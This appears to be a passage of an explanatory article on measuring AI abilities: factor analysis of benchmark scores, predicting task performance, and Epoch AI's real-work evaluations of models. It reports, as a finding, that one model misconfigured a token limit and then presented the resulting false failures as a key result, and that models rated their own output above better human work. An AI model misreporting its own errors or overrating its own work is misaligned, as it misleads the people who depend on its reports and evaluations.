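Here *x* is the list of a model's scores, *f* is the model's levels of a few hidden abilities, *L* is how strongly each score depends on each ability, and *e* covers effects specific to each test, such as an odd format or chance. Researchers estimate the hidden abilities from the pattern of scores across many models.

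When the test-takers are language models rather than people, what looks like general intelligence may just be size, because larger models do better at almost everything. In a standard factor model of the 19 tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and it was correlated with model size.

The thesis proposes a model with two changes. It lets each ability depend partly on the logarithm of the number of weights, and it assumes that scores rise along an S-shaped curve from the guessing rate towards 100%. This gave three main abilities, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. They correspond roughly to simple counting and parsing, judgements about meaning, and keeping track of things over many steps. The curve seems to be the main reason the dominant factor split up, because a version with the curve but without model size gave almost the same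 figures (41%, 37% and 14%).

Predicting scores on a new task is a better test of such abilities. The thesis set aside one task at a time and estimated the abilities from the other 18. It then used the lower 80% of scores on the task it had set aside to learn how that task depends on the abilities, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method and 3.56 for predictions from size alone.

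The new method predicted better than size on all 19 tasks, but it beat the earlier method on only 12, and that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of the advantage came from a single task, working out when someone was free during the day. The study is therefore good evidence that estimated abilities predict more than size does, but only weak evidence that this way of estimating them is the best.

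The method needs scores from many models, and the 4,395 used are less varied than they might seem. An earlier study of the same leaderboard reduced 3,862 models to 591, partly by removing redundant ones. All 19 tasks are also multiple-choice, so skill at that format could be mistaken for part of an ability. The analysis finds groups of related tasks, but a person has to name them.

### Predicting performance on real work

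A tester can give a claim a chance to fail by using it to predict results under new conditions. Voudouris gives the example of a self-driving car tested on roads with different amounts of fog and different numbers of bends. Suppose it copes with 90% of straight roads in fog and 80% of winding roads in clear weather. If fog and bends cause failures independently, it should cope with about 72% of winding roads in fog (0.9 × 0.8). If it copes with only 40%, its two abilities don't combine as predicted, and more tests on straight or clear roads would not have revealed this.

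People make a similar prediction when they use benchmarks to infer how well AI will do a job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks of realistic office tasks and other digital work. They expected progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness. But because the tasks were well defined and fairly self-contained, even high scores would not imply that AI could do someone's whole job.

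Epoch AI tested AI models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart describe the October 2026 round, in which six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including short research reports and interactive data tools. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task. Epoch then judged the work by the standards it sets for its staff.

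Hong and colleagues warn that the leading systems' 65% score doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to doing the job, since they may have met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these false failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

In November Hong tested GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which were nearly level at the top of Epoch's benchmark index. Graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, a gap that their index scores did not predict. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, but neither met Epoch's standard for employees.

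A month earlier, the two leaders had been close on both the index and the real tasks, so the index sometimes predicts well. Luck may also explain part of the 17-point difference. If the difference between two models varies by about 25 points from task to task, its average over the October round's 11 tasks has a standard error of about 7.5 points. The true difference could be anywhere from about 2 to 32 points. Adding tasks would narrow that range more than repeating the same ones, for the same reason that adding wordings does.

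The choice of tasks also affects the averages. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can already do well, the average will understate how much of the staff's work models can do.

Tests like this are also slow, and good results at Epoch wouldn't guarantee good results at a law firm, which would have to grade its own tasks. The firm can't yet safely leave the grading to models, because those in the November study rated their own output above better work by people.
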